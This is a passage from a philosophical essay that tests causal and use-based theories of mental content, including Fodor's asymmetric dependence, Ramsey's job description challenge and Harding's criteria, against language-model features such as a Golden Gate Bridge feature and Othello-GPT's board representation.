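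The table gives the likely results of breaking the link from the bridge's name, predicted from how such networks work rather than found by experiment.

| Other cause | Name link broken by ablation | Name link broken by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Description without the name | Survives, unless it works by first activating the pattern for the name | Survives, since descriptions alone could support a feature |
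| Picture | Survives if images have a separate route to the feature | Unclear, because it depends on how training joined pictures to text |
| Another bridge | Weak response survives | Survives if a bridge feature still forms |
| Fictional bridge | Survives if the story describes it without the name | Survives on the same condition |
| New misspelling | Fails if the cut comes after the network has merged the two spellings, survives if it comes before | Fails, or nearly so |

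The answer is simpler in the other direction. The name would still activate the feature if a researcher blocked images, removed the novel from the corpus or trained the network to ignore misspellings. It would also do so if most descriptions were lost.

Fodor's theory needs one link on which all the others depend. The name's link doesn't qualify if descriptions and pictures activate the feature independently of the name, and no other link in the table qualifies either. The links from pictures and descriptions would probably survive without each other. The fictional bridge's link does seem to depend on the link from descriptions, since the fictional bridge activates the feature by fitting a description, and a description of the real bridge would activate it even if the novel had never existed. The clearest asymmetric dependence is between a misspelling and the correct spelling, which are both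 strings of letters.

The feature's weak responses to other bridges support Fodor's theory less than they seem to. A sparse autoencoder counts a feature as active only when its input passes a threshold. Raising the threshold would remove these responses and keep the strong response to the Golden Gate Bridge, and no change of threshold would do the reverse. But this asymmetry follows from the strength of the responses alone, so the test gives the same wrong answer about the predator and the droneflies as the theories of largest dependence do.

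Retraining has a different problem. It shows which links had to form before others could, whereas Fodor's third condition concerns which links sustain others now. For example, pictures might activate the feature only because training paired them with captions containing the name. Retraining without the name might then prevent the picture's link from forming. But if the original training had built a separate route for images, ablating the name's route would leave that link intact. A retrained network also has new features. To decide which is "the" bridge feature, a researcher would presumably look at what each responds to, which is what the experiment was supposed to vary.

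Ablation tests for the right kind of dependence, but its result can vary with where the cut is made, as it does for the misspelling, and Fodor's theory doesn't specify where to cut. No ablation breaks the link from the bridge itself, because the bridge is not part of the network or its input. "If the bridge did not activate the feature" could describe a world in which engineers had demolished the bridge, the city had renamed it, or writers had ignored it from the start. These situations would affect the words differently.

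### Why the feature might mean the words

Fodor discussed the corresponding problem for perception in 1990. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs activate a state in a person only by producing one particular pattern on her retina. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer activate the state, but the old pattern still would. If the pattern stopped activating the state, dogs would stop activating it too. The link from dogs to the state therefore depends on the link from the pattern to the state, and not the other way round. Fodor's conditions then imply that the state means the retinal pattern.

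The same argument applies to a text-trained model if we assume for now that the bridge can activate the feature only through its English name. If San Francisco renamed the bridge tomorrow and everyone adopted the new name, new writing about the bridge would no longer activate the feature in an already trained model, though the old name still would. But if the old name stopped activating the feature, the bridge could no longer activate it either, so the feature means the name.

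The assumption that there is only one route is false. People recognise dogs by their bark as well as by their looks, and the bridge feature responds to text about the bridge in at least seven languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having several routes changes the problem but doesn't solve it. If any one word's link is broken, the bridge's link survives because other words sustain it. The old words' links would also survive if the bridge's link were broken, say by renaming the bridge in every language at once. No link is then fundamental, so Fodor's conditions assign the feature no content.

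Words in any language affect a feature in the middle of the network only through the activations in the layer before it, and a suitable pattern in that layer would activate the feature whatever words had produced it. The previous layer is therefore a nearer cause of the feature than words are. Because every word acts through this one set of activations, a feature is closer than a human concept to the unrealistic case of a single retinal pattern. If the nearest cause determines content, the bridge feature is about the previous layer.

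Fodor gave two reasons for denying that his theory implies that human thoughts are about sensory stimulation. Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. One natural defence of the theory is that the many strings that activate the feature have nothing in common except the bridge. English and Vietnamese names, descriptions and misspellings don't form a kind that any law would mention, so the only law that covers them all is a law about the bridge.

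The problem with this defence is that "writing about the bridge" covers the same strings. The objection that this property presupposes meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain, is serious for human thought but much weaker for a network. The meaning of human writing comes from human minds, so a theory of a network's content can take it as given. The feature might then mean something about a text, something like "this passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge".

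A better defence appeals to the people who wrote the training text. They wrote the words "Golden Gate Bridge" because the bridge was there. If nobody had responded to the bridge in writing, training would not have linked the words to the feature. If people had always called it the Marin Bridge, training would have linked that name to the feature instead. So the name's link to the feature depends on the bridge, but the bridge's link doesn't depend on any particular name. This asymmetry is in the right direction and explains why "Golden Gate Bridge" seems a better label for the feature than "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'".

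However, this asymmetry is historical. Once training is over, the name activates the feature regardless of what happens to the bridge or the people who write about it. Similarly, Pavlov's bell would still make the dog salivate if food stopped doing so today. A theorist who counts the writers' past responses to the bridge has no obvious reason to ignore the dog's past meals, and if those meals count, the theory again implies that salivation means food.

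The history of these links doesn't rule out the broader candidate either. The bridge became linked to the feature only because writing about the bridge, in whatever words, did, and that writing became linked to the feature only because the bridge had prompted people to write. Each link depends on the other, and on Fodor's theory mutual dependence determines no content.

This defence relies heavily on history. If writers had conspired to invent the bridge and had produced exactly the texts that now exist, training on those texts from the same starting point would yield the same network. The feature would be the same, and so would the dependences among its links from words, so no experiment on the network could distinguish this case from the real one. If the feature is about a bridge in one case and not in the other, only history can explain the difference, and relying on history in this way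 makes the account closer to Dretske's than to Fodor's. One version of Fodor's theory does require that $X$s have caused the state at some time. This would rule out the invented bridge as a content, but it wouldn't rank the real bridge above the words.

Fodor might have appealed to a present mechanism instead of history. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, discuss his comparison with counterfeit money. Almost everything that looks like a dollar bill is one, because the police suppress counterfeiting. Fodor thought that some mechanism similarly keeps the content of mental states aligned with the computations that use them, and he insisted that it operate in the present, which ruled out evolution. A model with fixed weights has no such mechanism. Retraining it every year on new writing would come closer, since the next model would respond to a renamed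 bridge by its new name. But the correction would arrive months late and in a new network, whereas Fodor required the links to fail together.

### Writers as experts

Putnam used elms and beeches to argue that the meaning of a person's words can depend on other people. Someone who can't tell the two trees apart may be in the same internal state when he thinks "elm" as when he thinks "beech", but his thought about elms is still true or false according to the facts about elms. On Putnam's view, his thought is about elms because experts can tell the trees apart. This is awkward for Fodor, who wanted a person's own causal links to the world to determine what his thoughts are about.

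According to Lee's (1995) review of *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor answered that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment. In both cases, a person knowingly puts herself in a position where she will come to believe something if and only if it is true. She can ask a botanist whether a tree is an elm, much as she can use litmus paper to test whether a liquid is an acid. Deferring to the botanist is part of how she gains knowledge, but it isn't part of what gives her word "elm" its meaning.

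If this is right, the people who wrote a model's training text could be instruments too. A network's elm feature might be about elms because botanists write "elm" after examining elms. The botanists' understanding of the word would not be part of the feature's content, just as the chemistry of litmus paper is not part of a thought about acid. This helps anyone who believes that features are about the world, because human intermediaries wouldn't automatically turn a state about elms into a state about what people say.

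Training differs from consulting an expert in at least one respect. Fodor's inquirer arranges the test knowingly, so must already be able to think about elms. A network in training receives whatever text the developers collected, and its elm feature has to get its content from that text in the first place. A trained model that searches the web to check a fact is more like Fodor's inquirer, but only if its states already have content.

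A more serious weakness is that an instrument is itself a proximal cause. Elms activate the feature through the botanist's report, and the report would activate it even if the botanist were lying. Fodor's comparison explains how a link that passes through other people can be reliable, but not why the feature should be about elms rather than reports of elms. His conditions favour the reports for the same reason that they favour the bridge's name.

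Putnam's appeal to specialists to defend the cat law doesn't help here. Specialists keep the law true because "cat" is a public word, and a biologist who uses it is using the same word as everyone else. A feature belongs to one network, so a biologist who says "cat" on meeting a cat doesn't thereby activate it.

How much a speaker relies on experts also matters. Brook and Stainton don't examine Fodor's treatment of experts, but they say his general strategy was to allow mismatches between content and computation as long as they are infrequent and, above all, unsystematic. Oedipus did not know that Jocasta was his mother, but a person who regularly failed to recognise such identities couldn't act effectively. Reliance on experts might count as exceptional for a person who can recognise most of the things he talks about, but a text-trained model relies on other people's reports for everything.

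### Why the links would depend on each other

Several critics in the 1990s, including Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, objected that Fodor assumed the dependence and never explained it. A mental symbol is presumably some neurochemical event in the brain, and it is hard to see why foxes can cause that event only because dogs can. The obvious explanation is that the symbol means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but Fodor cannot use it, because the dependence was supposed to explain the symbol's meaning.

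Putnam makes a similar point about the counterfactuals. If somebody asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat", he would want to know what situation the questioner had in mind. The natural answer is a situation in which "cat" refers to something else, and Fodor can't give that answer without presupposing reference.

A trained network allows a better reply than a brain does, because a researcher can specify exactly which connection she has cut and trace the effects through the weights. If a misspelling activates the feature only by first producing the pattern for the correct name, then we can explain the dependence completely by describing the circuit, without mentioning meaning. So asymmetric dependence as such is not mysterious. This explains why one string depends on another, but it doesn't provide a comparable mechanism by which the strings would now depend on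 the bridge.

It also suggests that asymmetric dependence is not enough for content. If a researcher broke the correct spelling's link after the two spellings had merged, the misspelling's link would also fail, but breaking the misspelling's link would not break the correct spelling's. Yet few people would conclude that the misspelling is a false claim that the correct spelling is present. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* argues more generally that some dependences of the kind Fodor described are irrelevant to meaning.

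A related problem is which of a cause's properties produce its effect. Fodor's second condition covers things that cause a state *as* things of a certain kind, and *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* finds a difficulty in his assumptions about which properties these are. The difficulty also arises in a network, where a passage activates the bridge feature by containing certain tokens in a certain order. The theory was supposed to answer the further question of whether the passage also does this as writing about the bridge, or as a remote effect of the bridge.

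### Steering and indistinguishable causes

Adams and Aizawa (1994) also described causes whose link to a brain event does not depend on any other link. A well-placed microelectrode could presumably produce any brain event, including the one supposed to mean "dog", whether or not dogs could produce it. If so, Fodor's second condition is rarely or never satisfied, and his theory applies to hardly any real mental states.

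This is mostly a thought experiment for brains, since few people have electrodes in the relevant places, but it is normal practice for networks. Steering activates the bridge feature without the bridge, its name or its picture causing the activation, and researchers can do the same with every feature of any network they have access to.

Defenders of Fodor might reply that a steered feature is in a different state from one that text has activated. Grindrod notes that steering has to push a feature beyond its usual range to produce noticeable results. But a researcher can also set the feature to a value that ordinary text produces, and then the activation is the same even if the model's output barely changes.

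Another reply relies on the word "actually" in the second condition, so that an intervention counts only if somebody performs it. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), a rival causal theory, sets aside unused microelectrodes in a similar way by considering only the causes that an individual has actually encountered. Applied to features, this restriction has the strange consequence that if researchers steered one copy of a model and left another alone, the feature would lose its content only in the first copy, although both had the same weights.

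The most reasonable reply is to count only causes that reach the feature through the network's input. This excludes steering and matches how people think about electrodes and drugs. But it adds an assumption about which circumstances are normal, and Fodor had hoped that dependence among laws would make such assumptions unnecessary.

Adams and Aizawa's other well-known counterexample uses jadeite and nephrite, two different minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. If jadeite had stopped activating a person's jade state, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Neither mineral's link to the state is more basic, so the state means neither one. It doesn't mean jade in general either, because jade's link fails whenever either mineral's link does.

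Text-trained models are especially prone to this problem. Putnam notes that people who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier", just as soldiers do, and doubts that one could break the link between impostors and the word without also breaking the link between real soldiers and the word. A person could at least learn to recognise some impostors. But an honest report about the bridge and a hoax may be identical word for word, and then no change to the network's weights could stop one from activating the feature without also stopping the other.

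Fodor's standard reply to such cases is that he offered only sufficient conditions for content, so a state that fails them may have content for some other reason. The cases therefore don't refute the theory. But if steering, hoaxes and alternative routes all make features fail the conditions, few features will satisfy them, and some other theory will have to explain the content of the rest.

### Things that do not exist

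People can think about unicorns, and about Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once posited near the Sun, though neither has ever caused a thought. Fodor could say that a law can connect the property of being a unicorn with a state even though nothing has that property, since unicorns would activate the state if there were any. This reply doesn't work for Vulcan, which would be an individual, not a kind. One could appeal to the property of being Vulcan, as one could to the property of being the Golden Gate Bridge, but then the theory would treat a planet that never existed the same way as a bridge that millions of people have seen.

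The reply about unicorns also conflicts with other parts of Fodor's work. Brook and Stainton distinguish two notions of information in *The Elm and the Expert*, one causal and one based on laws, which Fodor considered nearly equivalent. According to their analysis, his treatment of cases such as Oedipus works straightforwardly only with the causal notion, but unicorns require the one based on laws.

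Putnam uses the example of the word "witch", which could get its meaning from a law only if witches, supposing there were any, would cause people to say "witch". He doubts that this counterfactual has a clear sense, because anything that happened regularly in another possible world would follow that world's laws and so wouldn't really be magic. Even if the counterfactual is true, no natural science could establish it, and Fodor wanted a theory that relied only on the kinds of laws that sciences use.

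Alternatively, the concept of a unicorn might have parts. If it combines *horse* and *horn*, the theory need only explain these simpler concepts, which do have causes. Fodor could not easily adopt this solution because he held that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts. Putnam raises a further difficulty about words that do have definitions. Suppose that "superbillionaire" means a person with at least a hundred billion dollars, and that the few superbillionaires conceal their wealth and avoid the word. The word refers to them even though none of them ever causes anyone to say it. Fodor could exempt defined words, but we can't tell which words in a language have definitions until we have interpreted the language.

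Angela Mendelovici's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, concerns a property that nothing could have. Someone might represent objects as intrinsically heavy, and so infer that an object that is hard to lift on Earth would be equally hard to lift on the Moon. Their mental state responds consistently to the same ordinary objects, but it can't be responding to intrinsic heaviness, because nothing has that property. We still have to say that the state represents intrinsic heaviness in order to explain the mistaken inference.

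Things that don't exist are marginal in most discussions of human perception, but they are common in human writing. Unicorns, witches and planets that astronomers wrongly proposed appear in a model's training text as words, just as horses, nurses and Neptune do, and training could produce a feature for each of them by the same process. Fodor's theory would have to explain the content of the horse feature by a law about horses and explain the content of the unicorn feature in some other way, even though the links from words to the two features could be exactly alike.

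## The view that a mere detector is not a representation

Theories of carried information and of asymmetric dependence both explain what a state is about by what causes it. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that causes alone can't make a state a representation, no matter which causes a theory specifies. In his view, the state must also play a role that requires a representation.

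### The job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge asks every theory of representation to explain what a state does, within the system that contains it, that makes it a representation. A street map meets this challenge easily. A driver who can't see the next street can consult the map, which helps because its lines are arranged like the streets.

When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves forward, so the pin's position carries information about the trigger, and a loose sort of law connects the two. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the pulling of the trigger, because it only passes on a push. Ramsey thought that many supposed representations in neuroscience were like this. He called them receptors, which are states that a certain condition reliably activates and that then set off something else. Standard examples are the cells in a frog's eye that respond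 to small moving objects and the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

This objection differs from the disjunction problem. Even if Fodor had shown that the frog's cell depends only on flies, Ramsey would still have asked why anyone should call it a representation of flies rather than just a cell that flies activate.

He applied the argument to connectionist networks, the predecessors of today's language models. These networks had hidden units between their inputs and outputs, and connectionists routinely called the activity of those units representations. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, with 80 hidden units between the letters and the speech sounds. When they grouped the patterns of hidden activity by similarity, the vowels separated from the consonants, although nobody had given the network that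 distinction. A connectionist could argue that the network had learned a real distinction in its task, and that this helped explain how it pronounced unfamiliar words.

Ramsey argues that such results show only that hidden units respond to some inputs and affect later units, as relays do. He repeated the complaint in 2017, in a passage that *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes with approval. Ramsey wrote that researchers had come to call essentially any causal intermediary between a network's input and output a representation, an outlook he considered "utterly vacuous".

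*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate activation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026) sees some value in this loose sense because it lets researchers ask, for instance, whether a layer keeps the information a task requires and discards the rest, without first settling what a representation is. But in this sense, a person's heart rate also represents her excitement. The loose sense also gives no account of error. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach the wrong way, even though her visual states carry as much information about the scene as before.

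Some defenders of neuroscience think its practice needs no such concession. *Evaluating Neural Representations*, a 2024 reply to Ramsey, argues that cognitive neuroscience studies how perception fits behaviour to an organism's surroundings, so the cause that best explains a sensory cell's activity is the object that matters to behaviour, not an intermediate step. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, add that Ramsey's argument is disputed and gives scientists no reason to abandon a line of research. These are fair reasons to mention flies when explaining what the frog's cell does, but they don't show that the cell does anything the pin doesn't, since we would also mention the trigger when explaining why the pin moved.

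### Indicators that acquire a role

Dretske had already offered an answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He agreed that indicating something is not enough to represent it. On his account, an indicator becomes a representation when it acquires its causal role *because of* what it indicates.

Dretske's example is a jay that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and becomes sick. Some state in the jay already responded to the butterfly's markings, and learning connects that state to avoidance, so the jay avoids the next monarch. The state causes avoidance only because it indicated monarchs while the jay was learning. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain what the jay does, and the state acquires the function of indicating monarchs. It can fail in that function when another butterfly has the same markings.

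Training a network does something similar, and a little calculus makes the comparison exact. Suppose a hidden unit with activity $a$ feeds a later unit through a connection of weight $w$. The later unit's input is $z = wa + b$ plus contributions from elsewhere, where $b$ is a constant that training also adjusts. Let $g = \partial L/\partial z$ be the rate at which the network's error $L$ grows as $z$ grows. Each training step changes $w$ by $-\eta\, a g$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Once training has set $b$ so that $g$ averages zero, the average change is

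$$\overline{\Delta w} = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}[a g] = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, g)$$

The weight therefore increases, on average, only if the unit tends to be active on examples where a larger $z$ would reduce the error. Suppose the unit is active mostly on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a larger $z$ makes the word "suspension" more probable. The weight increases because the unit tends to be active when that word comes next. This is very close to Dretske's condition, since this covariation explains why the unit has the effect it has.

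The jay's state indicated monarchs before the jay had any use for it. In a network, however, training also adjusts the connections *into* the unit, by an amount that depends on $w$. The unit comes to indicate bridge passages partly because later units already respond to it, so indication and use explain each other.

Ramsey did not think Dretske's condition was enough to make something a representation. A gunmaker chooses a firing pin because it moves when someone pulls the trigger and stays still otherwise. The pin has its role because of what it covaries with, yet it doesn't represent anything. Dretske explained how a part came to have its effects, but Ramsey was asking what the part now does. Having a function also doesn't make a part capable of misrepresenting. If a dropped gun goes off, the pin has malfunctioned without misrepresenting the trigger. This is a good reply to the argument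 that a feature must be a representation simply because training produced it.

### Harding's three criteria

Chalmers divides theories of content by whether they appeal to information (what a state responds to) or use (what the system does with the state). Dretske's later theory appeals to both. A theory also needs use to distinguish different attitudes to the same content. Chalmers points out that believing an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

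In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding turns the two ideas, and a requirement about error, into tests for language models. She divides a model at some layer. The layers below turn an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the layers above turn $h(s)$ into an output. She asks whether the activations at that layer represent a property $Z$ of the input, such as a word's part of speech, while the model performs some task.

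| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about $Z$ | Train a probe to predict $Z$ from them |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform the task | Remove the information, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance falls |
| Misrepresentation | An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input | Alter an activation so that the later layers treat the input as having a different value of $Z$, or correct one that is already wrong, and see whether the output changes accordingly |

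Harding illustrates the need for such criteria with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. By the first criterion, a probe should be able to recover parts of speech from the activations. By the second, removing that information should make BERT worse at judging grammar. By the third, changing the activation for "waltzes" from the verb pattern to the noun pattern should lead BERT to accept the sentence.

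The second test is hard because the researcher doesn't know how the later layers extract the information. Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for those layers. If the layers use a pattern that no probe has found, the researcher may remove a different pattern and wrongly conclude that the model does not use the information.

Under the third criterion, an activation is incorrect when the later layers, working as usual, process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse. Harding presents the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt them in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* as criteria for when activations qualify as representations.

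Yetman keeps the first two ideas and drops the third. He considers four conditions jointly sufficient for a state to represent something:

- it carries information about that thing;
- the system can exploit the information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

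The last condition is meant to limit what a state represents. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink the printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its user does with it has to do with ink.

Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. Yetman objects that a representation explains neither by itself. Someone with an accurate map will get lost if she always holds it the wrong way round, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do very well as long as she stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes conditions for beliefs, also calls the third criterion redundant for its purposes.

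Yetman is right that accuracy and success do not always go together. But Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and Yetman's own example meets it, since the second map is wrong about the side streets. If nothing could make a map wrong, it would be hard to say what it was a map of. The example of knowledge does not settle the question either, because a person who knows that it is raining also believes it, and that belief could have been false.

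Yetman's other complaint, that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, is more persuasive. A map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city, but a state that a model uses in a single test might be only a shortcut for that test.

Neither list clearly excludes the firing pin. Its position carries information about the trigger, the gun exploits this information, and the gun fires robustly when someone pulls the trigger. When a dropped gun goes off, the parts that act after the firing pin behave as though someone had pulled the trigger. To answer Ramsey's challenge, we therefore have to look more closely at *how* a system uses a state.

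### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence of use comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves. In each turn of Othello, a player places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model's vocabulary was the 60 squares that start empty, such as E6, and it received no information about colours, rules or the layout of the board.

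The team trained one version on expert games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the expert version and 0.01% for the random-move version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether the model had memorised games, the team trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, which Yetman takes as evidence that the model doesn't just look up moves in a stored table.

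Linear probes for the board had error rates of at least 20%. The 1.7% error rate came from probes with a hidden layer, applied to the seventh of the model's eight layers. The team then tested whether the model used the information these probes found.

They chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. Changing a single layer was unlikely to be enough. In one case they describe, the next layer restored the original disc because it could still use earlier, unedited activations. They therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

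In 1,000 test cases with boards that can occur in a game, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the edits had made no difference to the predictions. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have learned from any transcript what to do on those particular boards. The figures for these cases were 0.06 and 2.59. These results are strong evidence that the model computes its moves from something that corresponds to the state of the board.

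Later work corrected the description of that something. Li and colleagues had concluded that the model encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the encoding is linear if one asks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and not whether it is black or white. The reason for the earlier failure is simple. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc's colour is then

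$$c = m \times t$$

with $+1$ for black. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, so a linear probe can find $m$ and still miss $c$. Nanda and colleagues could also control the model's predictions by simple vector arithmetic, without the elaborate adjustments of the first study.

This correction shows what a theory of use can add to a theory of information. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "mine" and "yours" and "black" and "white", so the two descriptions carry the same information for them. But the rules for a legal move depend on which discs are the player's own, and the model also encodes the board in these terms. That is a good reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" as labels.

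In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. The original result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one small network, although this similarity doesn't by itself show that each model uses the features.

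### Information that a network does not use

The untrained copy of Othello-GPT is a simple example of the opposite case. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of squares, while linear probes on the copy's activations were wrong about only 27% to 29%. The board was partly decodable because even random weights preserve some record of the moves. But the network was not using this information to choose legal moves. It almost always chose illegal ones, and no training had adjusted its later layers to extract the information.

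Linear probes did only slightly better on the version trained on expert games, with error rates of about 24%. Yet that version chose legal moves about 95% of the time. These probes alone would barely distinguish a network that plays legally from one that doesn't. Probes may therefore detect information that a network ignores, or miss information that it relies on because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels.

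Trained networks can also carry information that their task gives them no reason to use. This answers the objection that an untrained network is too easy an example because it doesn't use anything. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. The models learned the task, and probes could still recover the property from them.

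Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways in which information can go unused. It may be irrelevant to the system's goals, as the texture of a maze's walls usually is to a rat looking for food. It may be relevant but in an unusable format. Signals from the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify the object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before it can use that information. Or the information may be relevant and easy to extract but still not affect behaviour. On the view that content is carried information, a state has content in all three cases, but on the more demanding view it has none, at least for that task.

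It is easier to show that a network uses some information than to show that it doesn't. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may have a second copy elsewhere, or may rebuild what the researcher removed, as the later layers of Othello-GPT did. The information may also matter only for other inputs, just as a rat might use the texture of a maze's walls only when it wants to climb out.

### Representations and causal mediators

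Neuroscientists are having the same argument about brains. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), describe four kinds of evidence that a neural response $r$ represents a feature $s$ of the environment. They define the first two as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

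where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. Sensitivity is high if one can infer the feature from the response, and specificity is high if one can infer the response from the feature. For the invented bridge feature that fires on 90% of bridge passages and 1% of others, sensitivity is about 0.63 and specificity about 0.37. The third kind of evidence is invariance, which is high when other features make little difference to the response once $s$ is fixed.

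The fourth is functionality, meaning that the brain uses the response downstream. In their example, a person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Activity that represents the apple's ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in judging ripeness. Activity in that area then covaries with ripeness but does not function as a representation of it.

John Krakauer and Ramsey reply that this sets the standard for representation too low. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that such research overstates what representations explain and predict, and that an explanation in terms of "causal mediators" works equally well. A causal mediator, like the firing pin, is a state through which one thing affects another. They would make evidence for representation depend on, for example, how higher-level computations "consume" the state.

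An intervention can show that a state is a mediator. Suppose an input $s$ produces a state $r$, which produces an output $d(r)$. If a researcher changes the state to $r'$ and the output changes to $d(r')$, then the state affects the output. But we would expect this result whether $r$ is a representation or only a mediator. Pushing a firing pin forward fires the gun, though the pin is only a mediator. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature makes a model talk about the bridge, but we would expect roughly the same from a mere trigger for bridge-related words.

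Interventions are more informative when they test how a state's effect depends on other states. In Othello, changing one disc may make a move legal, make another illegal or do neither, depending on the discs around it. After edits to Othello-GPT's record of the board, the model's predictions followed the rules of the game for the edited board. If its record of E6 were a simple trigger, editing it would tend to favour the same moves each time. In the version trained on random games, Li and colleagues found that the squares that mattered most to a prediction were nearly always the ones that made the move legal.

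This looks like the consumption that Krakauer and Ramsey ask for. It also makes the model's record of the board more like a street map than a firing pin. In 2007 Ramsey accepted that maps and models inside a system could be genuine representations, because the system uses their structure in place of the structure of something else. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, discuss this idea as a response to the uneven standards cognitive scientists use to attribute representations. The evidence that Othello-GPT has such a structure is only suggestive. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, neighbouring squares tended to be close together, but a jumbled version of the grid appeared even for the untrained network.

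Features in larger models can be tested in the same way. The Texas feature that Lindsey and colleagues traced made "Austin" more probable when the prompt asked for a capital. If it also makes "Houston" more probable when the prompt asks for the largest city, later layers are combining it with the question. A feature that raised the probability of the same few words whatever the question would be much more like a relay.

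Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, computational explanation, state this kind of test more generally. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping $\tau$ from activations to the algorithm's variables. For Othello, the requirement is roughly that, for every edited activation $h'$,

$$d(h') = \mathrm{Legal}(\tau(h'))$$

so that editing the network has the same result as editing the board and applying the rules. The test is worth little if $\tau$ may be any function whatever. One could then choose a mapping that first computes the network's output and afterwards finds a board to match, and any network that made legal moves would pass, however it worked. The linear mapping that Nanda and colleagues found is better evidence than a complicated probe, because it leaves so little room for this. Geiger and colleagues suggest studying such questions in connection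 with generalisation and prediction, which also fits the Othello case: the mapping should continue to work on boards that played no part in choosing it.

A defender of mediators can accept all these results and say that Othello-GPT contains 64 mediators, one for each square, which later layers combine by a function that happens to match the rules of Othello. No further intervention will refute her, since her description and the representational one make the same predictions about every edit. In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson argues for a similar conclusion about brains. She maintains that neural representations remain posits of a theory, against philosophers who think that experimenters can observe and manipulate them directly.

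The mediator description doesn't explain why the model plays legally. The function from mediators to moves produces legal moves only when the 64 mediators match the actual board, and saying that they match or fail to match treats them as correct or incorrect. The idea of a representation also helps researchers decide where to look. Aizawa, in *The Evidence for Representations*, recalls that Edward Tolman inferred in 1948 from the behaviour of rats in mazes that they had cognitive maps. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells that they took to represent a rat's position only in 1971. Li and colleagues likewise had a reason to search for 64 squares among the 512 numbers in each activation only because they suspected that the model kept track of a board.

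Interventions can therefore distinguish a state that a network ignores from one that it uses, and a simple trigger from a state that later layers combine with others, as a person using a map would. Once these distinctions are made, calling a state a "representation" rather than a "mediator" does not describe a different mechanism. Frances Egan starts from much the same observation in arguing that content is an explanatory gloss.

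## The view that content is an explanatory gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that brains contain structures that scientists call representations and that these structures cause behaviour. But in her view, what the structures represent is not part of the mechanism. A computational theory specifies the function a mechanism computes, the steps it uses to compute it and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Everyday contents such as "edge" or "fly" belong to a gloss, an informal description that a theorist adds to show how the theory explains an ability such as seeing or catching prey.

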